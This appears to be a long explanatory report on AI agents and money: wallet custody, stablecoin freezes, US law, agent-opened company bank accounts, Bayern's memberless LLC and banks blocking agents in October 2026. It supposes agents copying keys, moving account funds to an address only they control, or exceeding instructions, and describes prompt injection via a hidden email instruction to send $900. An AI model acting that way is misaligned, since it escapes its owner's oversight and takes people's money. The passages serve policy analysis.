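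More recent figures are no better. The median seller on Base took in $2.50 in August 2026, according to Bitquery, and fewer than 6% of July's sellers received any payment the next month. But of the roughly 1,300 sellers that had taken ten or more payments in July, about three quarters were still selling in August. An agent with a service that people want could therefore have a steady income, but like the agents of AI Village and the radio stations, it would first have to find customers.

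### Who controls the new wallets

Coinbase introduced its Agentic Wallets on 11 February 2026. Reppel and Nickerson (2026) write in *Introducing Agentic Wallets* that agents need to be able to hold and manage money independently. The agent can make purchases without anyone approving each one, but the private key stays in secure hardware at Coinbase, where the agent can't see it. The user limits how much the agent may spend per session and per transaction, and Coinbase automatically blocks transfers it considers high-risk.

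The next table compares three of the new wallets with one whose key only the agent has.

| | Coinbase | Circle | MoonPay | Agent's own key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the key? | Coinbase, in secure hardware | Circle's computers, in two parts that need the user's credential | The user, on their own computer | The agent |
| Who sets the limits? | The user | The user; 100 USDC a month by default | The user, who can insist on confirming each payment | Nobody |
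| Who can halt a payment? | Coinbase | Circle | The user, with a confirmation device | Nobody at the wallet |
| Whose identity? | The user confirms an email address | An adult user confirms an email address and accepts responsibility | The user passes a check to open an account for ordinary money | Nobody's |

In Circle's arrangement, the key consists of two shares, and a transfer requires both. Circle describes the user as having custody because the company can't move the money without the user's involvement. But Circle also hosts the computers that store the shares, screens transfers against sanctions lists, and rejects any that exceed the spending limit, so it can prevent the user from spending the money.

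Circle's *Agent Platform Terms of Use* (2026) are clearer than the advertising about who is in charge. They define an agent as a tool acting for a natural person, who must be at least 18 and is responsible for everything the agent does, including the actions of any further agents it creates. Circle may delay or refuse requests, may end a user's access at any time without notice, and limits its own liability to $250.

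Confirming an email address is a weak identity check, and a user's promise that they are an adult verifies nothing. Users usually face a stricter check when they buy coins with ordinary money. Circle leaves these purchases to other companies, which may ask for identification. MoonPay, which sells cryptocurrency to the public, says its customer first verifies and funds a wallet, and the agent can then trade on its own.

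MoonPay gives the agent the most freedom of the three. The key stays encrypted on the user's computer, and MoonPay can't recover it if the user loses it. The user can connect a Ledger, a small device on which a person has to confirm every transaction. Without one, any software that can operate the wallet can spend the money. The wallet also accepts coins from elsewhere, so the user doesn't have to buy them through MoonPay.

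Other companies have chosen designs closer to Coinbase's. MetaMask, which makes a popular cryptocurrency wallet, offers agents a version whose keys are stored in secure hardware on a server. It calls this self-custody, meaning that the user, not the agent, is supposed to be in control.

None of these limits is guaranteed to work. Circle warns in its terms that its limits may fail to stop some unintended payments, for example because of software errors. *I-HITL* (2026), a security study, tests how robust the controls on Circle's spending limits are.

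### A key that only the agent has

An agent doesn't need any of these companies. It can run a short program to generate a private key and an address, as the illustrator's laptop did, without anyone's approval. The agent controls whatever arrives at that address as long as nobody else obtains the key.

Developers generally advise against letting an agent create and solely control its own key. Base warns that if an agent creates a key during a conversation, the key enters the text the model reads, and logs or other software may expose it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that unilateral control is a poor fit for agents in any case, and recommends spending caps, lists of approved recipients, and a way to revoke the agent's authority in an emergency.

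An agent could avoid the leak by writing the key to a file without displaying it. But the person who runs the server could still read the file, unless the key was in a sealed processor like the one *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes. The agent would also have to protect its only copy from its own mistakes. It might not do this reliably, since Claudius invented a payment account and Gemini mistook its own errors for software bugs.

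The usual advice protects the owner's money but also keeps agents dependent. Most developers will probably follow it because few people want to give a program money they can't get back. The danger comes from exceptions, such as a developer who wants an independent agent, or an agent that copies a key it was only supposed to use. Stablecoin Insider, a trade publication, points out that a locally held key bypasses Circle's spending limits and sanctions screening, and that its owner should treat it as active until the address is empty. If the owner and the agent both have the key, either can take the money by moving it first.

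### Frozen stablecoins

Even the sole holder of a key doesn't fully control the stablecoins at its address. USDC and its larger competitor, Tether's USDT, are smart contracts that record how many coins each address holds. The issuer can add an address to a blocklist, and the contract then rejects every transfer from it. An agent with $500 at that address could still see its balance and sign payments, but the payments would not go through.

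Tether said in February 2026 that it had frozen about $4.2 billion of its tokens over suspected links to crime. Circle has frozen far less. AMLBot, a company that checks cryptocurrency payments for signs of crime, counted about $109 million frozen by Circle from 2023 to 2025, compared with about $3.3 billion by Tether. Both totals predate the Binance theft. Tether often freezes coins when police ask, whereas Circle has generally waited for a court order or a sanctions listing.

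Circle states in its terms that its compliance measures do not enable it to freeze the assets in an agent's wallet. That may be accurate for the wallet software, but Circle also issues USDC, and as the issuer it can block the same address in the coin's contract.

Freezing is a strong defence against an agent that investigators already know about, but it requires somebody to notice the address and identify it as a problem. Circle would have no reason to look at an agent that had quietly earned $500 from selling forecasts.

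### The GENIUS Act

The GENIUS Act, which became US law on 18 July 2025, requires companies that issue dollar stablecoins to be technically able to seize, freeze or destroy coins when they receive a lawful order. They must also back the coins fully with reserves such as cash and short-term government debt. The Act treats issuers as financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering, so they have to identify their own customers and watch for suspicious activity.

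The main provisions take effect by 18 January 2027. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, proposed detailed rules on reserves and redemption in February 2026. In April, the Treasury proposed rules on money laundering and sanctions, which also cover an issuer's ability to block transfers between other people's wallets. From July 2028, exchanges and similar companies may sell Americans only stablecoins from approved issuers or from foreign issuers that meet comparable conditions.

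The act does not require everyone with a wallet to prove their identity. An agent that receives four cents from a buyer is not Circle's customer, so Circle has no duty under the act to identify it. But an issuer that wants to do business in the United States must be able to freeze any dollar coin it offers to agents.

The act also leaves in place the identity checks at the off-ramp and the bank. An exchange without identity checks, such as THORChain, can't be used to avoid these, because it only swaps one cryptocurrency for another.

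### What an agent can buy with coins

Few sellers outside the cryptocurrency business accept coins. Luna could not have paid most of its bills with them, since a landlord, a tax office and a candle wholesaler normally expect dollars. But an agent that runs on a server has unusual needs, and coins can pay for several of them.

- **Data and software services.** x402 sellers offer market data, financial information and tools for developers, usually at a price per request.
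- **Language models.** OpenRouter, Qu and colleagues' example, accepts cryptocurrency.
- **Servers and storage.** Some hosting companies take coins. On Akash, an online market for computing, owners of spare machines compete to run a customer's software.
- **Domain names.** The American registrar Namecheap accepts bitcoin, so an agent could get an address for its website.
- **Human work.** Agents can hire people through RentaHuman, and some freelancers accept stablecoins directly.
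- **Gift cards and phone credit.** Bitrefill sells these for cryptocurrency, which lets a buyer shop indirectly at stores that want ordinary money.
- **Financial bets.** Hyperliquid and Polymarket take stablecoins, though most of the agents in the trading contests would have done better to keep theirs.

Reppel and Nickerson expect agents that pay for their own computing, data and storage to create "truly self-sustaining machine economies". The list supports the part of that prediction about spending. An agent with $500 in USDC could spend a dollar an hour for about three weeks without using a bank. It would then need new revenue, and x402 sellers as a group have little.

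Paying in cryptocurrency removes the bank from a purchase, but the seller can still refuse the customer. A hosting company that accepts bitcoin may still ask for a name, and it can close an account that attracts complaints. A parcel bought with a gift card still needs someone to receive it.

The scarcity of sellers is a bigger obstacle for an agent trying to grow a business than for one trying only to keep running. The latter can buy the computing and model calls it needs from the few sellers available.

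### Whether anyone can disable such a wallet

Under the rules of large ledgers such as Bitcoin and Ethereum, nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet, as enthusiasts for independent agents often say. No company can delete an address or change its key, and a valid transfer of bitcoin or ether will normally go through as long as someone on the network is willing to process it. Smaller networks offer less assurance because a few operators may be able to agree on an exception, as Hyperliquid's did when they ended trading in JELLY.

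The claim is false for most dollar-linked coins, the kind agents use. USDC accounted for 99.6% of the money that Hodge traced through x402. A few alternatives, such as Liquity's LUSD, have no freeze function, but an agent holding one must exchange it before paying almost any x402 seller.

An agent could keep its savings in ether and convert $10 to USDC whenever it needed to buy something, so a freeze on its USDC would cost it no more than $10. But ether fell 41% in a year, which would have reduced savings of $1,000 to $590, a larger loss than most agents are likely to suffer from freezes.

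Facilitators could also refuse to relay an agent's payments. On Base, one facilitator handled 64% of all x402 payments in Ling and colleagues' data. Its refusal would be inconvenient but would not block the agent's payments entirely, because a seller can choose another facilitator or submit the payment directly to the blockchain.

Switching off the agent does not disable the wallet. If the only copy of the key was on the server, the coins stay publicly visible at their address, but nobody can spend them.

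## Companies and bank accounts opened by software

An agent can now apply for an ordinary bank account as well as generate a cryptocurrency address. Since spring 2026 Meow, an American financial technology company, has let agents open business accounts, make payments from them and form the companies that own them. Each company still needs a verified person behind it. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that an American company could lawfully operate without such a person and act on software's decisions. No confirmed example is publicly known, and a bank would probably refuse such a company an account.

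A company with a bank account can pay sellers who refuse stablecoins, and it can sign a lease.

### From one instruction to a bank account

Meow began in April 2026 with accounts and payments, and described the agents in its announcement as opening accounts "on behalf of users". On 28 May it added company formation, and its chief executive went further, writing in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* that "each agent can run its own LLC" (Arvanaghi, 2026). An LLC, or limited liability company, is a common kind of American company whose owners, called members, are usually not responsible for its debts.

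According to the Miami Herald's *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money*, an agent can do all this from "a single typed instruction", though in practice the instruction starts a longer process. Meow's Bryce Crawford (2026) writes in *Form Your LLC in Claude* that he pasted in one prompt and Claude asked what kind of company he wanted, in which state, under what name, and who would own it. He then proved his identity on his phone.

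Claude registered the company in Delaware and applied to the US Internal Revenue Service for a company tax number. When the number arrived, it submitted the bank application. After the bank's review, Claude gave Crawford an account number, issued a card with a $5,000 monthly limit and sent the company's first invoice.

Crawford answered questions about the source of the company's funds and told Claude whom to bill, for what and how much, although he calls the identity check the only step that needed a person. An agent that had found its own customer could have supplied the billing details itself. Crawford's customer was a friend who had agreed to receive a test invoice, so his account is no evidence that the company could earn anything.

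### Who has to do what

The next table combines Crawford's account with Meow's *Onboard a business entity via the API*, the instructions for software that applies directly.

| Step | The agent can | It also takes |
|---|---|---|
| Company | File the papers with a state | The state's acceptance |
| Tax number | Send the application | A named individual, and the IRS's approval |
| Owners and officers | Enter their details | At least one person as the main signer |
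| Identity | Pass on a link | A check on each of those people |
| Documents | Upload them | Proof of incorporation and, for a US company, of its physical address |
| Submission | Confirm that it has authority to apply | A review that can end in rejection |
| Payments | Request a transfer | The owner's approval, or limits the owner has set |

In *Founder Identity Verification*, Crawford (2026) explains that another company, Plaid, checks the founder's identity. The founder photographs a government identity document, takes a selfie, and gives a home address and a Social Security number. The agent learns only whether the founder passed. A founder from abroad can use a passport, and the bank decides case by case whether that is enough.

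An agent can't take a selfie that matches a passport, but Meow's instructions for software include an alternative. Anyone with the system's access key can type in an owner's name, date of birth, address and Social Security number, which Meow then checks. The instructions for this route don't include a selfie. If they are complete, the owner has to be a real person but may not have to do anything.

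That seems to conflict with *How do I handle beneficial ownership for joint ventures*, in which Meow tells all owners to complete Plaid's check themselves. The difference matters because an agent could buy stolen details, much as North Korea's remote workers did. Those details would still have to match official records and get past a reviewer, and the user whose key the agent used would be easy to find.

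Proving a company's physical address is a similar but smaller obstacle. Meow accepts a utility bill, a bank statement or a lease as proof. A program running on a rented server has none of these, so somebody has to let it use their address.

Once a founder has passed the check, Meow reuses the result for further companies. One person could therefore set up ten companies for ten agents, and would be responsible for all ten. This would take several days, because the IRS normally issues only one company tax number per responsible person per day.

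Meow's *Form a business and bank account with your AI agent* names Grasshopper Bank, an FDIC member, as the provider of banking services. Meow is not a bank and does not hold the deposits. Grasshopper reviews applications, so it can reject an agent that has passed Plaid's and Meow's checks. The instructions for software offer a second type of account, labelled only "crb".

By default, an agent can't move money on its own. In *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account*, Crawford (2026) writes that the owner can approve each payment by text message or in a chat, or let the agent make transfers and spend on cards up to chosen limits. The agent has its own connection to Meow, so it doesn't have to log in as the customer. In October 2026, several large US banks moved to block agents from logging in that way.

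Crawford also promised in April that the AI would never see the account number. In his June walkthrough, however, the number appears in the chat with Claude. The agent may need it to tell customers where to pay, but anyone who tricks the agent can then learn it.

Meow's accounts can send and receive USDC and USDT, so an agent that is paid in stablecoins for its forecasts has an off-ramp, as long as a person has passed the check. The accounts have no monthly fee and no minimum balance. Delaware charges an LLC $300 a year, or 82 cents a day, which the spreadsheet agent in the first example could pay from its $4 daily surplus.

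### Accounts from Ant and Wirex

Ant International, the payments company behind Alipay+, introduced Account for Agent in September 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) describes it as a business account that an AI agent can hold. Ant checks the agent's identity, monitors its activity in real time and lets the business intervene.

Checking an agent's identity is different from a KYC check. It can establish which program is making a payment and whose instructions it follows, but the program can't be sued if the payment is fraudulent. The Paypers' *International launches AI-native financial stack* lists the account as part of WorldFirst for Enterprise, a product for companies, so the account holder of record is most likely the business, whatever the account is called.

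Ant promises to cover all losses when someone tricks an agent with a malicious prompt or the agent misreads an instruction, while Meow relies mainly on limits and approvals. Ant's promise could encourage businesses to give their agents more freedom, but it also gives Ant a strong reason to cut off careless agents. Through Ant's protocol, agents can pay one another as little as $0.000001.

In November, the payments company Wirex began giving AI agents their own accounts. According to The Paypers' *Wirex launches Navoka AI payments agent*, each agent gets a debit card, stablecoin wallets and an IBAN (an international bank account number), and spends from these without using the user's own account. The user sets the permitted merchants, countries and daily limits, which the agent can't change. If the user withdraws access, Wirex erases the machine the agent runs on.

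### Why the bank asks for a person

American banks must identify their customers under a regulation that grew out of the 2001 USA PATRIOT Act. Before opening an account for an individual, the bank must obtain a name, a date of birth, an address and an identification number. It must then verify the customer's identity within a reasonable time, using documents, other sources such as databases, or both. Some banks and their contractors use a selfie for this, though the regulation does not require one.

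A company can be a bank customer in its own right. The bank asks for its name, a physical address and a tax number, and can use its registration papers to verify that it exists. If this were the only rule, software with a properly registered company might be able to open an account without a human involved.

A separate regulation, in force since 2018, requires banks to apply two tests to identify the people behind a company, known as its beneficial owners.

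- **Ownership.** The bank identifies every individual who owns at least 25% of the company, directly or through other companies. At most four people can meet this test.
- **Control.** The bank identifies one individual with significant responsibility for running the company, such as the chief executive. There must always be one.

If five friends each own a fifth of a company, none meets the 25% ownership test, but the bank still needs the name of whoever runs the business. Meow likewise asks applicants to list owners with stakes of 25% or more and requires one main signer. For a joint venture, it traces the parent companies back to individuals, so adding another company doesn't remove the need to name a person.

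The IRS also requires a company applying for a tax number, unless it is a government body, to name an individual as its responsible party. Naïve, which sells identity checks for businesses run by agents, argues that every such step, including registering the company, depends on someone who has passed KYC. This is slightly overstated, because American states generally don't verify the identity of people who register companies and often don't ask who the owners are.

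The federal Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury's FinCEN bureau, starting in 2024. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States, so only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report. The exemption did not change banks' own duty to ask companies who owns them.

The exemption from federal ownership reporting makes little difference to a software agent with a Delaware company and a bank account, because the bank collects the same information. A company with only a cryptocurrency wallet could now exist without its owners being listed in any federal register. It would still need a registered agent, a person or firm in the state that accepts legal papers for it.

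A British company must have at least one human director, and since November 2025 new directors and people with significant control have had to verify their identities with Companies House, the official register. In the European Union, banks look for the people who own or control a company, usually through a stake of more than 25%. If they find nobody, they record the company's senior managers instead. Under either system, a software agent running a company would need a person to fill one of these roles.

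### Bayern's company without members

In "Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC", Bayern, who teaches at Florida State University, proposed a way to remove the person. He developed the idea in later articles and a book. The method has four steps.

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement, the private document that sets the company's internal rules.
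3. The agreement commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides.
4. She resigns as a member and leaves the company with no members at all.

Any money she put into the company stays there. American law treats the company as a legal person, so it can own a server, hold a bank balance, sign contracts and go to court. The company acts on the program's decisions, so the program doesn't have to be a legal person itself, and no legislature would have to grant rights to AI.

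LLC laws are written for companies that have members. Under the uniform act, a model law that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argues that an operating agreement can override this rule, because the act lets agreements change any rule except those it lists, and the 90-day rule isn't listed. The founder could therefore write into the agreement that the company continues without members.

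Bayern also offers a fallback for states that require a company to have a member. A founder could set up two companies, make each the sole member of the other, and resign from both. Each company would then have a member, but a bank that tried to trace their owners would find only the two companies, each owned by the other.

The argument relies on the unusual freedom that LLC law gives founders to design a company. It also depends on a court accepting that legislators gave up a basic assumption about companies by leaving one rule off a list.

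### LoPucki's warning

Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, accepted Bayern's reasoning and was alarmed by it. In "Algorithmic Entities" (2018), he warned that companies without human controllers would do best in crime and terrorism, where their advantage over human-controlled companies would be greatest. A company would also give an algorithm an identity it could use to trade, accumulate wealth and conceal from its business partners that no human was in charge.

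LoPucki did not think governments could easily prevent this. He argued that software could lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries, and that a company can quickly move its registration if one state changes its laws. States compete for the fees that companies pay, which discourages them from being strict. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, especially in the United States.

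The Corporate Transparency Act would have required most small American companies to report to the federal government who controlled them, but the 2025 exemption put domestic companies back roughly where they were when LoPucki wrote. A founder could have lied in the report, but that would have been a crime and might have left evidence.

His prediction about crime is less convincing. Prison can't deter software, and fines deter it only if it cares about money, but a criminal agent still gains little from a company that no human owns. Human criminals already use shell companies with a hired person as the supposed owner, and that person can do things a memberless company can't, such as pass an identity check. An agent stealing money could also use a wallet without forming a company.

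### Would statutes, courts and banks allow it?

In "Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues" (2018), the lawyer Matthew Scherer rejected Bayern's reading of the statutes. He argued that legislators allowed a company to survive briefly without members so that it would not collapse when, for instance, its only owner died. In his view, the 90 days give the heirs time to find a new member, and a court should not read them as permission for a company to go without members permanently.

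Such a court could find some support in the uniform act, which defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members. Once the last member has left, it is at least doubtful whose agreement the document is, and nobody is left to amend it. Under the law of Delaware, where Crawford formed his company, an LLC that loses its last member also normally dissolves unless a new member joins within a set period, 90 days by default.

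No American court is known to have ruled on Bayern's design. Such a case would probably come from an unpaid supplier or an injured customer who had found nobody to hold responsible. A judge facing that plaintiff would have little sympathy for a reading of the statute that lets a program control the company.

Banks are the more immediate obstacle. A memberless company can pass the ownership test without reporting any owners, but the control test still requires an individual who runs the company, and the founder has resigned. The company could hire a human manager, but that manager would have to pass the bank's checks and could refuse to carry out the program's decisions. A manager who only pretended to run the company would risk prosecution for lying to the bank.

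The remaining option is a company that owns cryptocurrency and never opens a bank account. Bayern's original title mentioned bitcoin alongside "independently wealthy software", and the idea is strongest with cryptocurrency because no bank has to approve. But a company is also least useful in this case, because an agent can hold bitcoin without one, and most people who would value a company's signature also want to be paid in ordinary money.

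### Attempts and prohibitions

Wyoming came closest to the idea in 2021, when it allowed an LLC to call itself a decentralised autonomous organisation and be managed by smart contracts. American CryptoFed became the first to register that July. These organisations can be run by software, as Bayern describes, but they are not memberless. Their members are usually people who hold a token and vote with it.

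There is no well-documented case of a founder completing all four of Bayern's steps. This is fairly weak evidence that nobody has tried, because the last step is a resignation that the founder need not announce. Outsiders would learn of an unannounced attempt only if somebody sued the company or a bank asked who ran it.

Idaho ruled out legal personhood for AI in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, in laws that also deny it to animals and parts of nature such as rivers. These laws may not affect Bayern's design, because the legal person in it is an LLC, which every state already recognises.

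Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from owning or controlling property, including financial accounts. It would also bar them from serving as a company's director, officer or manager, and whatever they produced would belong to the people or organisations responsible for them. A Missouri bill, the AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act, has similar terms.

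A ban on AI managers would make Bayern's operating agreement much harder to defend in Ohio, but the founder could register in another state, as LoPucki expected. A broad ban on AI controlling property could also affect ordinary services, because an agent allowed to spend $5,000 a month on a company card arguably controls that money. Courts would have to decide whether an owner who sets the limit and can cancel the card still controls the money.

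### Who owns the money and who moves it

Suppose a programmer passes Meow's identity check, lets his agent transfer up to $1,000 a day and stops looking at the account. The agent sells logos, collects the payments and pays for its own server. Legally, all the money belongs to a company the programmer owns. He can revoke the agent's access with a click and keep everything, and the agent has no claim against him.

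In practice the programmer decides nothing. The agent sets its prices and chooses its customers and suppliers, and for most purposes his existence makes no difference to them. Under Qu and colleagues' scheme, the agent could reach level 2 this way, since it would cover its own costs through an account tied to somebody else's identity. To go further, it would need a server and a means of payment that the programmer can't shut off.

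The account may also help the agent get coins that only it controls. If the programmer has allowed stablecoin transfers, the agent could send $1,000 a day to an address whose key only it has, and empty a $10,000 account in ten days. The programmer would still own the company and have to report its income to the IRS. A court might also recognize the coins as his, but it would have no one to order to return them.

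A memberless company could end up in the same position. A judge could dissolve it and appoint someone to collect its assets and pay its debts. That person could take over the bank account with a court order. If the company also held coins at an address whose key was in a sealed processor, the order would help only if the coins' issuer was willing to freeze and replace them. Truth Terminal's foundation avoids this problem by leaving the wallet with human custodians, who can obey a court.

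## How large US banks shut out agents in October 2026

Between 13 and 22 October 2026, news emerged that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Charles Schwab, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley were blocking or limiting outside AI agents in their customers' accounts. Wells Fargo lets customers use agents at their own risk, but reserves the right to block them. The banks fear fraud and expensive mistakes, and they also stand to lose cheap deposits. The restrictions target agents that people use to manage their money. An agent trying to build its own capital would probably also depend on somebody else's account, so the same restrictions could stop it.

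### From Muse to Wells Fargo's new terms

In June, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reported that two industry leaders had told a banking conference that banks had not designed their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer.

Meta released its assistant Muse in early September. Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts* describes Muse as an agent that can browse the web, fill in forms, negotiate and make purchases, with free cover of up to $1,000 per claim if something goes wrong. The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* reports that Muse topped the download charts that month and that bank shares came under pressure because investors thought agents might move customers' savings to better-paying accounts. OpenAI released its own agent, Dots, a few weeks later.

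On 13 October, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts that the bank would not let in "just any outside agent" because of the risk to clients and the bank. A spokeswoman said the bank was already blocking such agents. The next day, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told CNBC that a person should approve any money leaving an account. On 16 October, Schwab and Citigroup described their own restrictions.

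On 22 October, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article, that unvetted agents were already getting into accounts at American banks. Morgan Stanley had also begun to block them.

The following table is based mainly on a comparison by National Law Review, with later changes added.

| Company | What it forbids or limits | What it still allows | Who bears a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Agents logging in with a customer's password, sending money or paying bills | Reading some data through an approved connection | The customer, under terms effective 1 January 2027 |
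| Bank of America | Agents' access to deposits; it wants a person to approve payments | Reading balances through an approved connection | Undecided in October, the customer by November |
| Charles Schwab | Unauthorised agents logging in or moving money | Reading balances; it is building a connection for agents | No new rule reported |
| Citigroup | Agents logging in or making transactions on its platforms | Limited reading through certain approved providers | The customer, under terms updated in November |
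| Wells Fargo | No general ban, but it may block particular agents | Use of agents at the customer's own risk | The customer, from 24 November |
| Morgan Stanley | Outside agents on its platforms | No exception reported | No new rule reported |

The entry on Bank of America's later terms comes from TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, which also reports that Citizens and PNC made changes similar to Citi's. Ally Bank emailed customers in November to warn that an agent could misunderstand them and lose a lot of their money.

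Neither the Axios story on the restrictions nor a Reuters report of the same day confirmed that a customer had lost money, according to Gulf News. Axios's anonymous sources claimed that some agents had phoned bank call centres or seemed to go beyond their instructions, but a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not seen rogue agents on its platforms. The banks were therefore acting mostly on what agents might do.

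### Passwords and approved connections

Suppose a Chase customer wants an agent to keep track of her spending. She can connect it in two ways.

In an approved connection, she chooses which data to share, and a company such as Plaid passes the data from the bank to the agent. Many of these connections use a token, a code that gives access only to the data she agreed to share. The agent can see that she has $2,300 and spent $140 on taxis, but it can't use the connection to move her money. She can later cancel the permission without changing her password. Under Wells Fargo's *Connect Account Information Terms and Conditions*, for example, the bank keeps sharing data until the customer tells it to stop.

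Alternatively, she can give the agent her username and password. The agent logs in to the bank's website as she would and can then do anything she can do there, including paying strangers, even if she only asked it about taxis. National Law Review points out that the bank's systems apply no separate limits to the agent and keep no separate record of its actions.

The bank has trouble telling the agent from the customer because a password proves only that somebody knows it. A second check, such as a code sent to the customer's phone, doesn't help much if she passes the code on or the agent can read her messages. The bank can look for other clues, such as a login from a data centre or unusually regular clicks, but an agent that works in her own browser has the same device and internet address as she does. La Opinión's *Los bancos empiezan a cerrarles la puerta a los agentes* adds that the bank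 can't check what she asked the agent to do, or prove afterwards which payments she had authorised.

A source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block transactions by agents using customers' logins. JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, was more cautious, saying the bank blocks services that rely on shared passwords when it can, according to Exame's *Bancos dos EUA restringem agentes de IA no acesso a contas* (2026).

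Only Schwab has given figures. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, spoke of blocking attempts in the "tens and twenties" each week. That is very few compared with the more than 10 million downloads of Muse mentioned in The Business Times' *Your AI agent could soon manage your money. What could go wrong?* Perhaps hardly any Schwab customers hand over their passwords, or perhaps Schwab misses most of the agents that use them. Its figures include only the attempts it noticed, so we can't tell from them which is true.

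JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* also require an agent to identify itself at all times, label its traffic and answer truthfully when asked whether it is human. The bank can easily block agents that comply, but an agent that lies may still get in. The rule could still be useful in court, because the bank can accuse that agent's developer of breaking its terms.

### Fraud and mistakes

An agent with a password can cause a loss by mistake. It might pay a bill twice or misread "move $100" as "move $1,000".

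Fraudsters can also take control of an agent through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in something it reads. For example, a customer asks her agent to pay a $90 electricity bill, but an email in her inbox contains invisible instructions to send $900 to another account. FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* cites the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, which warns that such an attack could empty an account. The institute thinks agents don't resist these attacks nearly well enough and shouldn't have access to accounts yet.

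The weakness is real, although the institute represents companies that would benefit from keeping agents out. The agents in *Agent Money Benchmark* often paid twice for the same data just because a seller asked. La Opinión cites a Reuters report that several American banks now restrict their own agents too, with separate logins, fixed permissions, limits on how long they can run, and emergency switches. The banks would have little reason to do that if the danger were only an excuse to keep competitors out.

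### Who pays for an agent's mistake

In the electricity example, the bank received a valid password, the customer never asked for the $900 payment, and the agent's developer didn't intend it. The fraudster ought to pay but has probably disappeared.

The banks hold customers financially responsible for what their agents do. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) states that the bank may treat an agent's requests as if they came directly from the customer. JPMorgan's new agreement has the same effect, and makes customers responsible even when an agent exceeds the authority they gave it. JPMorgan probably wouldn't need this rule if it could reliably keep agents out.

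Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) notes that federal consumer law may still protect customers. The main law is the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which limits how much a consumer can lose through an unauthorised transfer and doesn't let a bank remove that protection through its contract terms. But the limit covers only unauthorised transfers, and under the regulation that implements the act, a customer who gives someone her password is generally responsible for that person's transfers until she tells the bank to stop accepting them.

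Regulators wrote this rule for people. If an agent misunderstands its owner, the bank can argue that the owner gave it the password and so authorised what it did. But if a fraudster has taken over the agent, the owner can argue that she never gave the fraudster anything. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect such cases to test the limits of existing law. The act protects only consumers, so a company whose agent emptied its business account couldn't rely on it.

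Making customers liable gives banks less reason to prevent losses, even though banks are much better at detecting strange payments than their customers are. Ant, by contrast, promises to cover such losses itself. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, favours making AI developers liable for what they build. But in November, when a senator asked Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for a senior Treasury post, who should pay for a rogue agent's transfer, she declined to take a position.

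### The $47 billion in cheap deposits

Another motive, which Dimon did not emphasise, is the profit banks make on checking deposits. American checking accounts pay 0.1% a year on average, and many balances earn nothing. Banks can lend that money at a much higher rate and keep most of the difference.

A household with $5,000 in an average account earns $5 a year. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, has in mind alternatives that pay 3.3% to 5%, which would earn the household $165 to $250. Most people either don't bother to move the money or need it within days to pay a bill. An agent could move it to the better-paying account every evening and bring it back when the bill was due.

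The Paypers relays the Financial Times' figures for the three banks with the most to lose. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, or 16% of their liabilities. If they had to pay 3% on all of it, the yearly cost would be

$1.6 trillion × 0.03 = $48 billion

The published estimate is $47 billion, presumably because the deposits come to slightly less than $1.6 trillion before rounding. That cost would equal close to half of the three banks' combined annual earnings.

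The estimate assumes that agents eventually reach every dollar of these deposits. More generally, the annual cost to the banks is D × m × r, where D is the total of these deposits, m is the share that customers would move unless the bank paid interest on it, and r is the annual interest rate. If m were a quarter, the cost would be about $12 billion a year.

*AI agents are coming for your bank's easy money* (Mukherjee, 2026) cites a McKinsey estimate, part of a calculation of global payments revenue, that $65 billion of banks' income from deposits is at risk. Three American banks are unlikely to account for almost three quarters of that, so $47 billion is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast. Even $12 billion gives the banks a good reason not to rush to let agents in.

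The damage could also spread beyond bank profits. Slok argues that banks use these deposits to fund lending, so losing them would affect the wider financial system. Senator Ruben Gallego, who questioned Jurata, raised the possibility that agents could start a bank run. If a million people use the same agent and it decides that a bank looks unsafe, they could all withdraw their money in the same hour.

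### The case for letting agents in

Supporters of agents argue that the money belongs to the customer, who should be able to choose who manages it. Banks already allow this when the manager is a person. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (May 2026) lets a customer appoint a delegate with a separate username and password. Some delegates can only view an account, while others can also make transactions. The customer is responsible for everything a delegate does, including transactions the customer did not want.

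This is close to what an agent would need. If the agent had its own login, the bank would know when it was acting, could limit it to $200 a day, and could shut it out without locking out the customer. But unlike a human delegate, an agent can't go to prison for stealing the money, and a trick that deceives one agent could work on a million others.

The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026) quotes the technology investor David Sacks, who wrote that most of the activity Axios reported came from customers sharing their logins, and that "these are in no way cyberattacks". A banking source similarly told Reuters that an agent's access isn't automatically unauthorised if the account holder gave it the password. Sacks wants banks to support agents that follow a user's directions, and gives the example of American Express, whose customers can connect their accounts to Muse, limit what it may do and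 revoke its access.

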